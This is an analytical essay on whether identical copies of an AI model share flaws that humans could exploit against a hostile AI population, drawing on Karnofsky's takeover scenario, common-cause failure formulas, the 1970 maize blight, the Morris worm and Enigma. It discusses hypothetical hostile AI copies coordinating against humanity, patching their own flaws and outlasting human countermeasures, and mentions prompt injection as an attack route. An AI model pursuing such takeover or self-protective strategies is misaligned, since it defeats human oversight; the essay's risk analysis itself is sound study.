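# Shared Weaknesses of Identical AI Copies as an Advantage for Humans

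## The argument from shared flaws

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can load it onto thousands of machines, and each copy will have all the skills of the original. Some people who write about the risks of AI think this ease of copying could let AI systems overpower humanity, even if no single system were cleverer than a capable person. The argument from shared flaws, made in reply, is that copies share weaknesses as well as skills, so people who discover how to disable or mislead one copy may be able to do the same to all of them.

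### Winning by numbers

In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. Older accounts, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, had imagined a machine vastly more intelligent than people, with plans and weapons that nobody would see coming. Karnofsky's AI systems need only do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He set aside why they might turn on humanity and asked readers to suppose that they did and that they coordinated.

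Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who has just finished training already has the hardware to run an enormous number of copies. Using Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of the computing that human-level AI would need, Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each running copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky called this number a starting point, since the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for cheaper ways to run themselves.

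His AI was hypothetical, and he placed it around 2036. Estimates based on real chips now approach the same range. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI's hardware could support about 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) counted AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or sending messages. They found that the chips produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models (33–171 million at any one moment, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page), or billions on cheaper ones. Capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold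 in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). The size of the population is therefore no longer speculative, though it remains uncertain whether each agent is worth a remote worker.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar picture in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The powerful AI he has in mind could run as millions of instances on the hardware used to train it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could take on unrelated tasks or work together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

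### The reply in six premises

Karnofsky answers several objections to his argument: that AI systems have no bodies, that rival systems would hold one another in check, that humans would see warning signs, and that humans could switch off the servers. He does not answer the objection from shared flaws, which needs six premises when stated in full.

1. Copies have the same model weights, the numbers that training produces.
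2. An input that makes one copy fail therefore tends to make the others fail.
3. Humans can find such an input.
4. They can deliver it to a large part of the population.
5. They can do so before anyone repairs the flaw.
6. The effect is large enough to decide the contest.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. The first is true of exact copies by definition. The fourth concerns reach, the fraction of a population that a harmful input can get through to. The fifth concerns the repair window, the time between the first use of a flaw and when it stops working across the population. A flaw with wide reach and a repair window of ten minutes may be less useful than one that affects a tenth of the copies for a month.

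No single historical case tests every step of the argument. Uniform crops and computers are evidence about how far damage spreads once something exploits a weakness shared by a whole population. Programs that play the board game Go have lost to repeatable tricks, which bears on whether humans can find a flaw in a system stronger than they are. The Allies read messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine, during the Second World War, but any use of this secret weakness might have revealed it. Robotaxi fleets that failed together are evidence about the size of the effect, though shared model weights did not necessarily cause the failures. Language-model agents are the most similar to the systems in Karnofsky's argument, but so far there has been no war like the one he describes.

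Most writing on AI risk treats sameness among AI systems as a danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that few organisations can afford to train the largest models, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and share their failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. Amodei uses the same observation against the hope that good AI systems would restrain bad ones, since companies train their systems with similar techniques that may all fail together. In his example, the shared failure is that the systems become hostile. The argument from shared flaws assumes a population of AIs that is already hostile and concerns whether its uniformity then helps humans. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as open research questions both how a common foundation might help agents cooperate and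 how to keep it from making them fail together.

### What copies have in common

Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how an AI model responds. A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies have the same weights but may have different instructions, memories and tasks. All of these reach a copy through its context, which is the text and other input available to it at a given moment.

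Copies of a language model with identical weights can behave differently. The model uses its context to assign a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Software draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. Two copies with identical contexts start from the same probabilities, but they can draw different fragments and diverge from there. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that a leading model attempting the same task several times under identical conditions sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because an unlucky draw can send it down a poor path. The divergence is limited, however, as successful runs took heavily overlapping paths on 58% of the tasks in a large benchmark, even when they came from different models.

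Copies usually work in different contexts too. One may be reading a contract while another repairs a database, perhaps with tools the first lacks. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a language model plus the software around it, including tools, communication protocols and memory. They advise that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent to test. They also warn that one adversarial prompt can trigger every agent that runs on the same model. The two statements are compatible only if "every" describes the worst case.

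An adversarial input is one chosen to make a system fail, such as an image with altered pixels, an odd move in a game or a passage of text. The most relevant kind for AI agents is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text placed in a web page, email or other material and treats it as an instruction. Such an input will often work on some copies in a large population and not on others. Suppose it succeeds in 60% of encounters, averaged over the situations the copies are actually in. If a million copies each meet it once, about 600,000 will fail, and the rest may fail the next time they meet it. So the second premise can hold even if the copies' behaviour varies a good deal, provided the success rate stays high across contexts; an input that works only when the context contains nothing else would be nearly useless.

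Developers can also alter the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Amodei's specialised groups would be made this way. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of another, so the new model has its own weights but picks up abilities, and possibly flaws, of the old one. An attack transfers when an input found against one model also works on another. Attacks almost always transfer between exact copies, because the copy on which the attacker practises and the copy under attack perform the same computation. Between different models, transfer depends on how similar the models are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites experiments in which inputs built to fool one model fooled others to the extent that the models had a common structure.

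A shared flaw is a weakness that every member of a population has because they all have the same origin or design. A monoculture is a population so uniform that its members tend to fail under the same conditions. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that the danger is that all the members have the same weakness, however robust each may be alone.

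Copies may share flaws because they have the same weights, run on the same operating software or depend on the same central services, and these sources are easy to confuse. The operating software is the set of programs that assemble each context, call tools and store memories. A bug in it can stop copies of unrelated models, and a programmer may be able to fix it without retraining any of them. Central services include data centres, networks, login systems and shared databases. When a data centre loses power, every copy running there stops, even if their weights differ.

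Karnofsky granted that humans could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers, but he expected hostile AI systems to prepare for this by acquiring property of their own, hidden or defended well enough that humans would hesitate to strike. Such a headquarters would protect the systems against the loss of central services, but not against flaws in their weights, which every copy carries wherever it runs. Similarly, an outage that halts a fleet shows that the fleet needs its network, but not whether an adversarial input would halt it.

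### The arithmetic of common causes

Engineers faced this problem long before AI, in plants and vehicles that rely on backups. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines a common cause failure as one in which two or more items fail within a specified time from a single shared cause, leaving the success of the mission uncertain. Such a failure requires both a cause and something that couples the items to it, such as the same design or maintenance crew. With AI copies, the coupling is their identical weights and the cause is an adversarial input.

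The beta-factor model is the simplest description in wide use. Let each copy fail with probability p on a given occasion, and let β be the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. A shared failure strikes every copy at once, with probability βp. Any other failure strikes one copy on its own, with probability (1−β)p, and the chance that N copies all happen to fail in this separate way is that number multiplied by itself N times. The chance that all N fail is therefore about

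βp + ((1−β)p)ᴺ

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Copies | Chance that all fail, no shared cause | Chance that all fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | 0.001 |

As N grows, the second term of the formula shrinks toward zero, while the first, βp, stays the same. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a software vendor's tutorial, works through the case of two hard disks that back each other up. The chance of system failure within a year is 0.0003 if the common cause is left out and 0.0016 if it is included. Engineers regard βp as a nuisance because adding backups doesn't reduce it. People hoping to stop a million hostile copies at once would have to rely on βp, because the other term would be close to zero.

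*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies nearly the same sum to groups of AI agents that vote on an answer. It concludes that eleven agents, each with a 5% error rate, could still be extremely reliable with a correlation of 0.99 between their errors, but the formula implies the opposite. At that correlation, the shared term alone is 0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95%, so the group would fail almost as often as one agent.

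Real populations seldom fail completely or not at all, and for the cases in between there is a second formula, the effective number of independent members. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies. It is 0 when one copy's failure carries no information about the other's and 1 when they always fail together. (In the example above, β = 0.1 produces a ρ of about 0.099.) The fraction of copies that fail will vary from occasion to occasion, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that fraction as

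(p(1−p) / N) × (1 + (N−1)ρ)

For M independent copies the variance would be p(1−p)/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives

M = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

So a million copies with ρ = 0.1 count as about ten. Adding more copies does not help, because M can never exceed 1/ρ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula to work on majority voting by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992.

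Measured correlations between AI agents are well above 0.1. In simulated prediction markets, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of agents running the same model. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine AI judges. It estimated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes and that a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a three-agent system whose members erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Models that aren't exact copies also share errors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*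 describes a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Giving agents different instructions helps only partly. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that errors common to all copies of a base model set a ceiling that neither more agents nor more varied prompts can raise.

These figures support the second premise, but less directly than they seem to, because hard questions make errors coincide even between systems that have no particular flaw in common. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* attributes the correlation between repeated samples from one model to these differences in difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that the amount of excess agreement a researcher finds depends on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions are compared.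 Humans gain no advantage from a question that everyone gets wrong. They need inputs that make the copies fail and leave people unharmed, and an error correlation on a forecasting test does not show how many such inputs exist.

ρ also doesn't determine how often a majority fails at the same moment. Two populations of a million copies could both have a failure rate of 10% and ρ = 0.1, yet fail in different ways. In the first, one input in a hundred makes every copy fail. In the second, half of all inputs make 0.5% of the copies fail and the other half make 19.5% fail, so a majority never fails together. Only the first has the vulnerability that the argument from shared flaws relies on; the second is just unreliable. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives another example, with a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12. If shared failures are all-or-nothing, most of the samples fail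 together 0.7% of the time, but the correlation alone guarantees only that the figure is no higher than 3.1%.

Both formulas also describe failures that happen by chance, but an adversary searches for them. Suppose one candidate input in a thousand triggers the shared flaw. Someone who tries candidates at random on a single test copy has a 63% chance of finding a working one within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 4,600, and can then send that input to the entire population. A shared failure that would be rare in ordinary use is therefore almost certain to be found by someone who searches long enough. However, the searcher needs a copy to test on, and the million hostile copies could find the flaw first by running the same search on themselves.

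## Uniform crops and uniform software

The word monoculture comes from farming. The usual example of its dangers is southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that spread through US maize fields in 1970. Computer security experts later borrowed the word for networks of machines that all run the same software.

### The flaw in American maize

To make hybrid seed, a seed company grows two lines of maize side by side and must stop the seed-bearing line from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which produce the pollen. From the early 1960s companies saved this labour by using Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which leaves a plant without working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a maize plant gets it only from its female parent. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, estimated that 85 to 90% of the maize grown in 1970 had the Texas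 cytoplasm.

The trait that attracted the seed companies came with a defect the breeders did not know about. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* links both to one protein in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Plants that make this protein are male-sterile and sensitive to certain fungal toxins. The common form of the leaf blight fungus, Race O, made no such toxin and did little harm. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* explains that a new form, Race T, did make one.

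The crop was varied in other respects. Art Hooker, one of the scientists who worked out the cause, noted in the spring of 1970 that breeders used many inbred lines and that the hybrids differed genetically, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*. This variety did not protect the crop because it lay in other genes. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes how researchers in Wisconsin, investigating an earlier disease, had already planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm and found that only those with the Texas type were susceptible. Measuring the crop's overall genetic diversity would therefore not have revealed the risk.

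There were warnings before the corn blight epidemic of 1970. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new fungus to 1961, in the Philippines, and its arrival in the Corn Belt to 1969. In 1970 it spread through Florida and the other south-eastern states between February and June, and wind then carried its spores as far north as Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or 15%, short of the forecast 4.8 billion, although drought caused part of the shortfall. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16%, worth some $8 billion today.

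Almost nine-tenths of the plants had the flaw, but the fungus destroyed only about a sixth of the crop. According to Bauer, this was because an epidemic needs a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and favourable weather at the same time. Some fields were almost a total loss, but drought held the fungus back in the western Corn Belt, where the plants were no more resistant.

The epidemic lasted one year. Seed companies turned to plants with normal cytoplasm, which workers had to detassel by hand and which, according to NDSU's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, did not perform as well. There was not enough of this seed in 1971, and the fungus had survived the winter, so it appeared in the Corn Belt earlier than the year before. Bauer attributes the recovery mostly to the weather. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July slowed the fungus. By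 late August only about 5% of the acreage surveyed had severe blight, and yields that year were the highest on record.

### Mixed rice

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) reports a trial of the opposite policy in Yunnan, China. Farmers working with the researchers planted mixtures of rice varieties in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, apart from single-variety control plots. They planted a glutinous rice susceptible to blast, the crop's main fungal disease, among resistant hybrid rice. Blast on the susceptible plants was 94% less severe than in the control plots, and their yield was 89% higher.

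Mixing the varieties did not make the susceptible rice more resistant, but it reduced the spread of the disease because a spore that left an infected plant was now likely to land on one it could not infect. This may not explain all of the gain in yield, since the glutinous plants were taller and may have caught more light in a mixed field, as ECHOcommunity points out. Some other combinations of varieties did not control the disease at all. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) pooled 102 studies of crops and other hosts and found that genetic diversity does protect populations, but that the amount of protection varies considerably between settings.

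### Computers with the same software

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. It got in through flaws in common utility programs and by guessing passwords. It could infect only Sun 3 and VAX computers running versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* reports estimates that it affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5–10% of an internet of about 60,000.

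The upper figure originally referred only to machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), MIT staff told a television crew that perhaps 10% of the institute's 2,000 machines had the worm. This was "a pure guess", but reporters applied it to the whole internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) put the internet-wide share at less than 5%.

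On either figure, most of the internet was never in danger, because most machines ran something else. The worm made 210 attempts on computers at the University of Pennsylvania in twelve hours and infected none of them. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that diversity is good and compared it to genetic diversity in biology. This protection was fragile, though. One of the worm's methods worked on the VAX and failed on the Sun only because Morris had not included code for the Sun, which Spafford says a programmer could have written in a matter of hours.

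Programmers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures within twelve hours of the worm's discovery, and most machines were back on the network by 8 November. The uniformity that helped the worm spread also helped programmers stop it. People across the country had the same source code and knew the same system, so a patch written in one place worked in all the others. Spafford therefore opposed any deliberate move to incompatible software, which he thought would leave fewer people able to respond to the next attack. Sites that had disconnected for safety recovered more slowly because the repair instructions came over the network. One warning he sent just after eight in the morning reached the University of Maryland at nine that night.

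Fifteen years later the internet was far more uniform. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, cited estimates that Microsoft's Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States and ran on more than 97% of computers. They distinguished redundancy from diversity: spare computers protect against random breakdowns but, as the common-cause formula also implies, do little against an attack that can reach them all. Their remedy was a rule that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or a government. (Even then, of course, one flaw might disable half of them.)

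Critics replied that attackers go after whatever is popular. An analyst quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* said that Apple's computers had plenty of viruses when they were more common, and that the weak point was the connections between machines. Popularity may explain which systems people attack, but not how far a single attack will spread.

Geer lost his job as a security company's chief technology officer after the report came out. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced that year that a new version of Windows would scramble its code to make it harder for worms to exploit. A manufacturer can thus sell everyone the same product and still vary the details that an attack depends on.

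The largest recent failure of this kind did not involve an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still worldwide because CrowdStrike's customers include many businesses that run critical services. CrowdStrike sent the update through a channel built to reach every customer, so it didn't have to spread from machine to machine like a worm.

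The repair was simple but slow. Someone had to start each computer in a restricted mode and delete one file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, because a machine that keeps crashing cannot easily download its own fix. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024) reported that a significant number were working again within days. The 1% figure matters to the argument from shared flaws because a failure that hits few members of a population can do great damage if the others depend on them. People attacking a population of AI copies might therefore not need to reach most of it.

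### Programs with different authors

Geer's remedy assumes that products from different makers have different flaws. Knight and Leveson tested a version of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They studied N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently once in a thousand runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million.

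In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program also had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases.

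But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together. Given how often each one failed by itself, independence would predict about 126.

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the shared faults, and those they had analysed all involved students from both universities. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people who have never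 met will make mistakes on the same parts.

How much this matters in general is open to dispute. The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a different experiment with 20 programs, in which fewer than 12% of the 61 faults showed any positive correlation and most of the shared ones were trivial. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that interest in the method has revived now that language models can write programs cheaply, but there is less reason to expect independence from versions written by one model than from the students' programs.

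The table also shows that writing the programs separately was far better than copying one, even though their failures were not independent. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one case, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right every time. If the 27 had been copies of a single program with the average failure rate, they would all have failed together about 700 times.

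### From maize to AI copies

AI copies with the same weights are more uniform than any of these populations. American maize plants shared one defect but otherwise varied in their genes, and two Windows machines may have different programs and settings. The copies can have different instructions and memories, but like the variety among Hooker's hybrids, these differences protect a copy only if they happen to affect the shared flaw.

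People had to replace maize seed between one season and the next, and technicians had to repair crashed computers. AI copies skilled enough to threaten humanity could repair themselves by writing patches, screening what they read, or fine-tuning their weights. Like the Unix programmers of 1988, they could apply one fix everywhere. Past repair times, which range from days to a year, therefore probably overestimate how long such a population would take to recover.

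Humans are a more dangerous enemy than a fungus because they can plan. Race T arose by mutation, spread when the weather allowed, and was visible in scattered fields a year before the epidemic. People can search for a flaw deliberately, test it in private on their own copy, and use it everywhere on the same day. But they lack the fungus's means of delivery. Each infected plant produced more spores, which the wind spread, whereas an adversarial input doesn't spread on its own unless the copies pass it to one another.

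Even the worst of these failures left 85% of the harvest, at least 90% of the internet and 99% of Windows machines unharmed. But nobody in these cases was trying to destroy everything. The worm contained no instructions to damage the machines it entered, and the CrowdStrike update was an accident. A deliberate attack on a flaw in the copies' weights might leave a smaller share unharmed.

An attack on a shared flaw would have to disable nearly every copy. A field of maize takes a season to regrow, but a surviving AI copy with access to the weights and working hardware could start replacements within minutes. If humans disabled 90% of a million hostile copies, the remaining 100,000 would have the same skills as the disabled ones. Unless people seized the hardware first, the population could soon return to its former size, although every replacement would have the same flaw until the survivors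 fixed it.

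## Enigma and the cost of revealing a known flaw

Survivors can repair a flaw only if they know about it. For much of the Second World War, the Allies read messages that the German navy had enciphered on Enigma, a machine used across most of its fleet. The navy kept using Enigma until the war ended. Each time the Allies acted on what they read, they risked showing the Germans where the information had come from.

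### What the machines had in common

An Enigma operator typed a message one letter at a time. Each keystroke sent a current through a plugboard and a row of rotors, wired wheels that turned as the operator typed, and lit a lamp showing the enciphered letter. The receiver recovered the message by typing the enciphered text into an identical machine with identical settings, so all the machines on a network had to be set up identically. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* explains that the daily key fixed the choice and order of the rotors, their settings and the plugboard connections for every operator on a given cipher. Anyone who worked out that key could read every message that any ship sent in the cipher that day.

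The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park also exploited the operators' habits. To find a key, they guessed a stretch of the original text, called a crib, and a machine called a bombe searched for settings that would turn the guess into the intercepted letters. German submarines sent weather reports in a standard code, and a shore station broadcast the same data in a weaker cipher that the British had broken. The Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines just to produce cribs. The Germans then had to announce when they had cleared the channels, and they often sent the same announcement in a hand cipher that Bletchley could read.

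Breaking a key let the Allies read only some of the German navy's messages, because each key soon expired and the navy divided its traffic among many ciphers. According to *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, by Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, the navy had up to forty ciphers by the end of 1943, 24 of them based on Enigma, and the Allies never broke some of them. If the machine corresponds to an AI model's weights, the keys correspond roughly to the contexts of its copies. Codebreakers at Bletchley knew of a weakness in every machine but had to work out how to use it for each cipher and each new key.

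In June and July 1941, the British used keys captured from two weather ships to read the main naval cipher without delay for the first time, and steered merchant convoys around the waiting U-boats. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) reports that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June and 120,000 a month in the rest of the year. Germany also moved a third of its operational U-boats to the Mediterranean in that later period. Hinsley cites a calculation that about 1.5 million tons of shipping escaped sinking, after allowing for the number of U-boats at sea. Erskine considers an estimate of that size simplistic.

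### Ten months without access

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to their own cipher, which the British called Shark, and to a new Enigma with a fourth rotor. Bletchley had worked out the fourth rotor's wiring in December 1941, but the German navy had replaced the weather codebook twelve days before the switch. Without the new codebook Bletchley had no cribs, and it could not read Shark for about ten months.

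According to Beesly and colleagues, U-boats intercepted 4% of North Atlantic convoys from June to August 1941, when the British were reading their Enigma messages at once, and 18% in the rest of that year, when the British read them after short delays. In the second half of 1942, without decrypts, the share was 34%. There were only slightly more U-boats on the convoy routes than a year earlier, so the loss of decrypts probably explains much of the rise.

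On 30 October 1942 the British forced U-559 to the surface near Port Said. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, took two codebooks from the sinking submarine, the new weather codebook and one for short signals. Fasson and Grazier drowned while trying to recover more equipment. According to Erskine (2008), *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, the books reached Bletchley on 24 November and the codebreakers first broke into Shark on 13 December.

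With cribs again available, the codebreakers found that the improved machine worked exactly like the old model at one setting of its fourth rotor. Sale notes in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* that only the U-boats and the naval high command had four-rotor machines, so they needed this setting to communicate with everyone else. The U-boats used it for their weather reports, which let a bombe test 60 rotor orders in about 17 hours instead of 442. Having to work with the old machines undid much of the benefit of the upgrade.

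On 10 March 1943 the Germans changed the weather codebook again, which shut out the codebreakers. They warned that the loss might last for months, but they were reading messages again within nine days by using the other book from U-559 to guess the wording of convoy sightings. Neither blackout depended on the Germans discovering the break. Beesly and colleagues attribute the separate U-boat cipher mainly to the growth of radio traffic, though fear of a leak prompted other changes at about the same time.

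### Cover stories and restraint

Secrecy had been poor at first. When the British captured the German patrol vessel Schiff 26 in April 1940, most of the sailors at the Scapa Flow naval base heard about it, according to Erskine. Later the Allies were much stricter. Kenneth Knowles, who tracked U-boats for the US Navy, recalled that only three people at its headquarters handled the decrypts. Commanders at sea received orders without learning what they were based on.

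The Allies also tried to give each attack another plausible explanation. Aircraft would "find" a U-boat before warships attacked it, or radio stations on shore would take bearings on its transmissions. Knowles said that he never ordered an attack without some such evidence, but it was sometimes weak. For one attack on a group of U-boats refuelling in the South Atlantic, he had a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial radio bearing. He recalled that the attack sank the tanker submarine and two others. His British counterpart, Rodger Winn, signalled "Too true to be good". The commander of a U-boat that survived questioned the security of the cipher, but his superiors were confident in it.

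Such attacks gave the Germans strong grounds for suspicion. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a US National Security Agency article, describes a German review which found that Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat rendezvous during part of August 1943. In the same month, a German agent in Washington reported that the Allies were reading the U-boats' orders. The naval command blamed radar and treason. Some attacks had no cover. After the Allies sank a submarine and a tanker in this way at an Indian Ocean rendezvous in March 1944, the navy introduced special cipher settings for each U-boat. It also conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read the cipher for a short time in 1943, but concluded that they could have done so only by obtaining all the key material.

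This mistake is understandable. Allied radar and radio bearings did locate U-boats, so the cover stories were often partly true. Captured keys were also a real danger, and the remedy was to issue new keys, which left the machine's weaknesses in place. The Germans had known since 1939 that Polish codebreakers had read Enigma before the war. But the prisoners they questioned could not explain the method, and German experts doubted that the Poles had done the enormous amount of machine work it seemed to require. The evidence was also scattered. Meyer reports that the naval command apparently never heard about the Polish success, while the armed forces' cipher bureau never saw the report from Washington.

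A ring that would have made Enigma's rotors turn less predictably was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off a decision because they still thought the machine was secure. In 1944 a young lieutenant named Frowein took only a few months to show that a codebreaker could recover the key from a crib of 50 letters. The navy ordered new rotors, but the order came too late.

Meyer concludes from this history that secrecy may have mattered less than the Allies believed. Allied doctrine held that any enemy knowledge of a codebreaking success would destroy it, yet the Germans had evidence of the break for years and the Allies kept reading German messages. The outcome could easily have been different, however, if the Germans had questioned a few more people.

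The Germans lost a similar advantage through one careless message. They had been reading the cipher that the Allies used to direct convoys, and they mentioned what they had learned in a message to their U-boats. The Allies decrypted the message and changed their ciphers. From June 1943, the German codebreakers could read almost nothing useful.

### When to use a secret flaw

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a mathematical model of this choice. They were writing about secret ways into an enemy's computers, and adapted an earlier model that Axelrod had developed to study surprise in war. The holder of a flaw can use it now or save it for a more important occasion, without knowing when one will come. The model has five quantities:

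- *s*, the stakes, is what the holder gains by using the flaw now.
- *S*, the stealth, is the probability that the flaw will still work in the next period if the holder uses it now.
- *P*, the persistence, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the holder does not use it.
- *w*, the discount factor, is the present worth of a gain of 1 in the next period.
- *V*, the value, is what the flaw is worth on average before the holder knows the current stakes.

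A holder who uses the flaw gains *s* at once. There is a probability *S* that it survives, in which case it will be worth *V* in the next period, or *wV* today. Using it is therefore worth *s* + *wSV* in total, while saving it is worth *wPV*. Using it is better when *s* + *wSV* > *wPV*, which simplifies to

*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the cost of revealing the flaw, which is the extra risk of losing it multiplied by the present value of still having it. If using the flaw adds no risk, *P* and *S* are equal and the holder should use it for any gain, however small.

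*V* depends on how the holder plans to act. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, a roll of a die sets the stakes in each period, *w* is 0.9, *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4. Suppose the holder uses the flaw on a roll of 3 or more. This happens two-thirds of the time and brings an average gain of 4.5. The value of the flaw is then

*V* = (2/3)(4.5 + 0.9 × 0.4*V*) + (1/3)(0.9 × 0.8*V*)

The solution is *V* = 5.77, so revealing the flaw loses the holder 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08. The holder should save the flaw on a roll of 1 or 2 and use it on anything higher, as the plan assumed. Acting on every roll above 1 would lower *V* slightly, to 5.75, and waiting for at least a 4 would lower it to 5.43.

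Low stealth, high persistence and rare but very large stakes all favour waiting. Axelrod and Iliev cite China's 2010 restriction of rare-earth exports as a case of acting too soon. China controlled 97% of world exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need. It cut off supplies after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and other countries then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Its control of the market would probably have lasted for years if it had waited for a more serious dispute.

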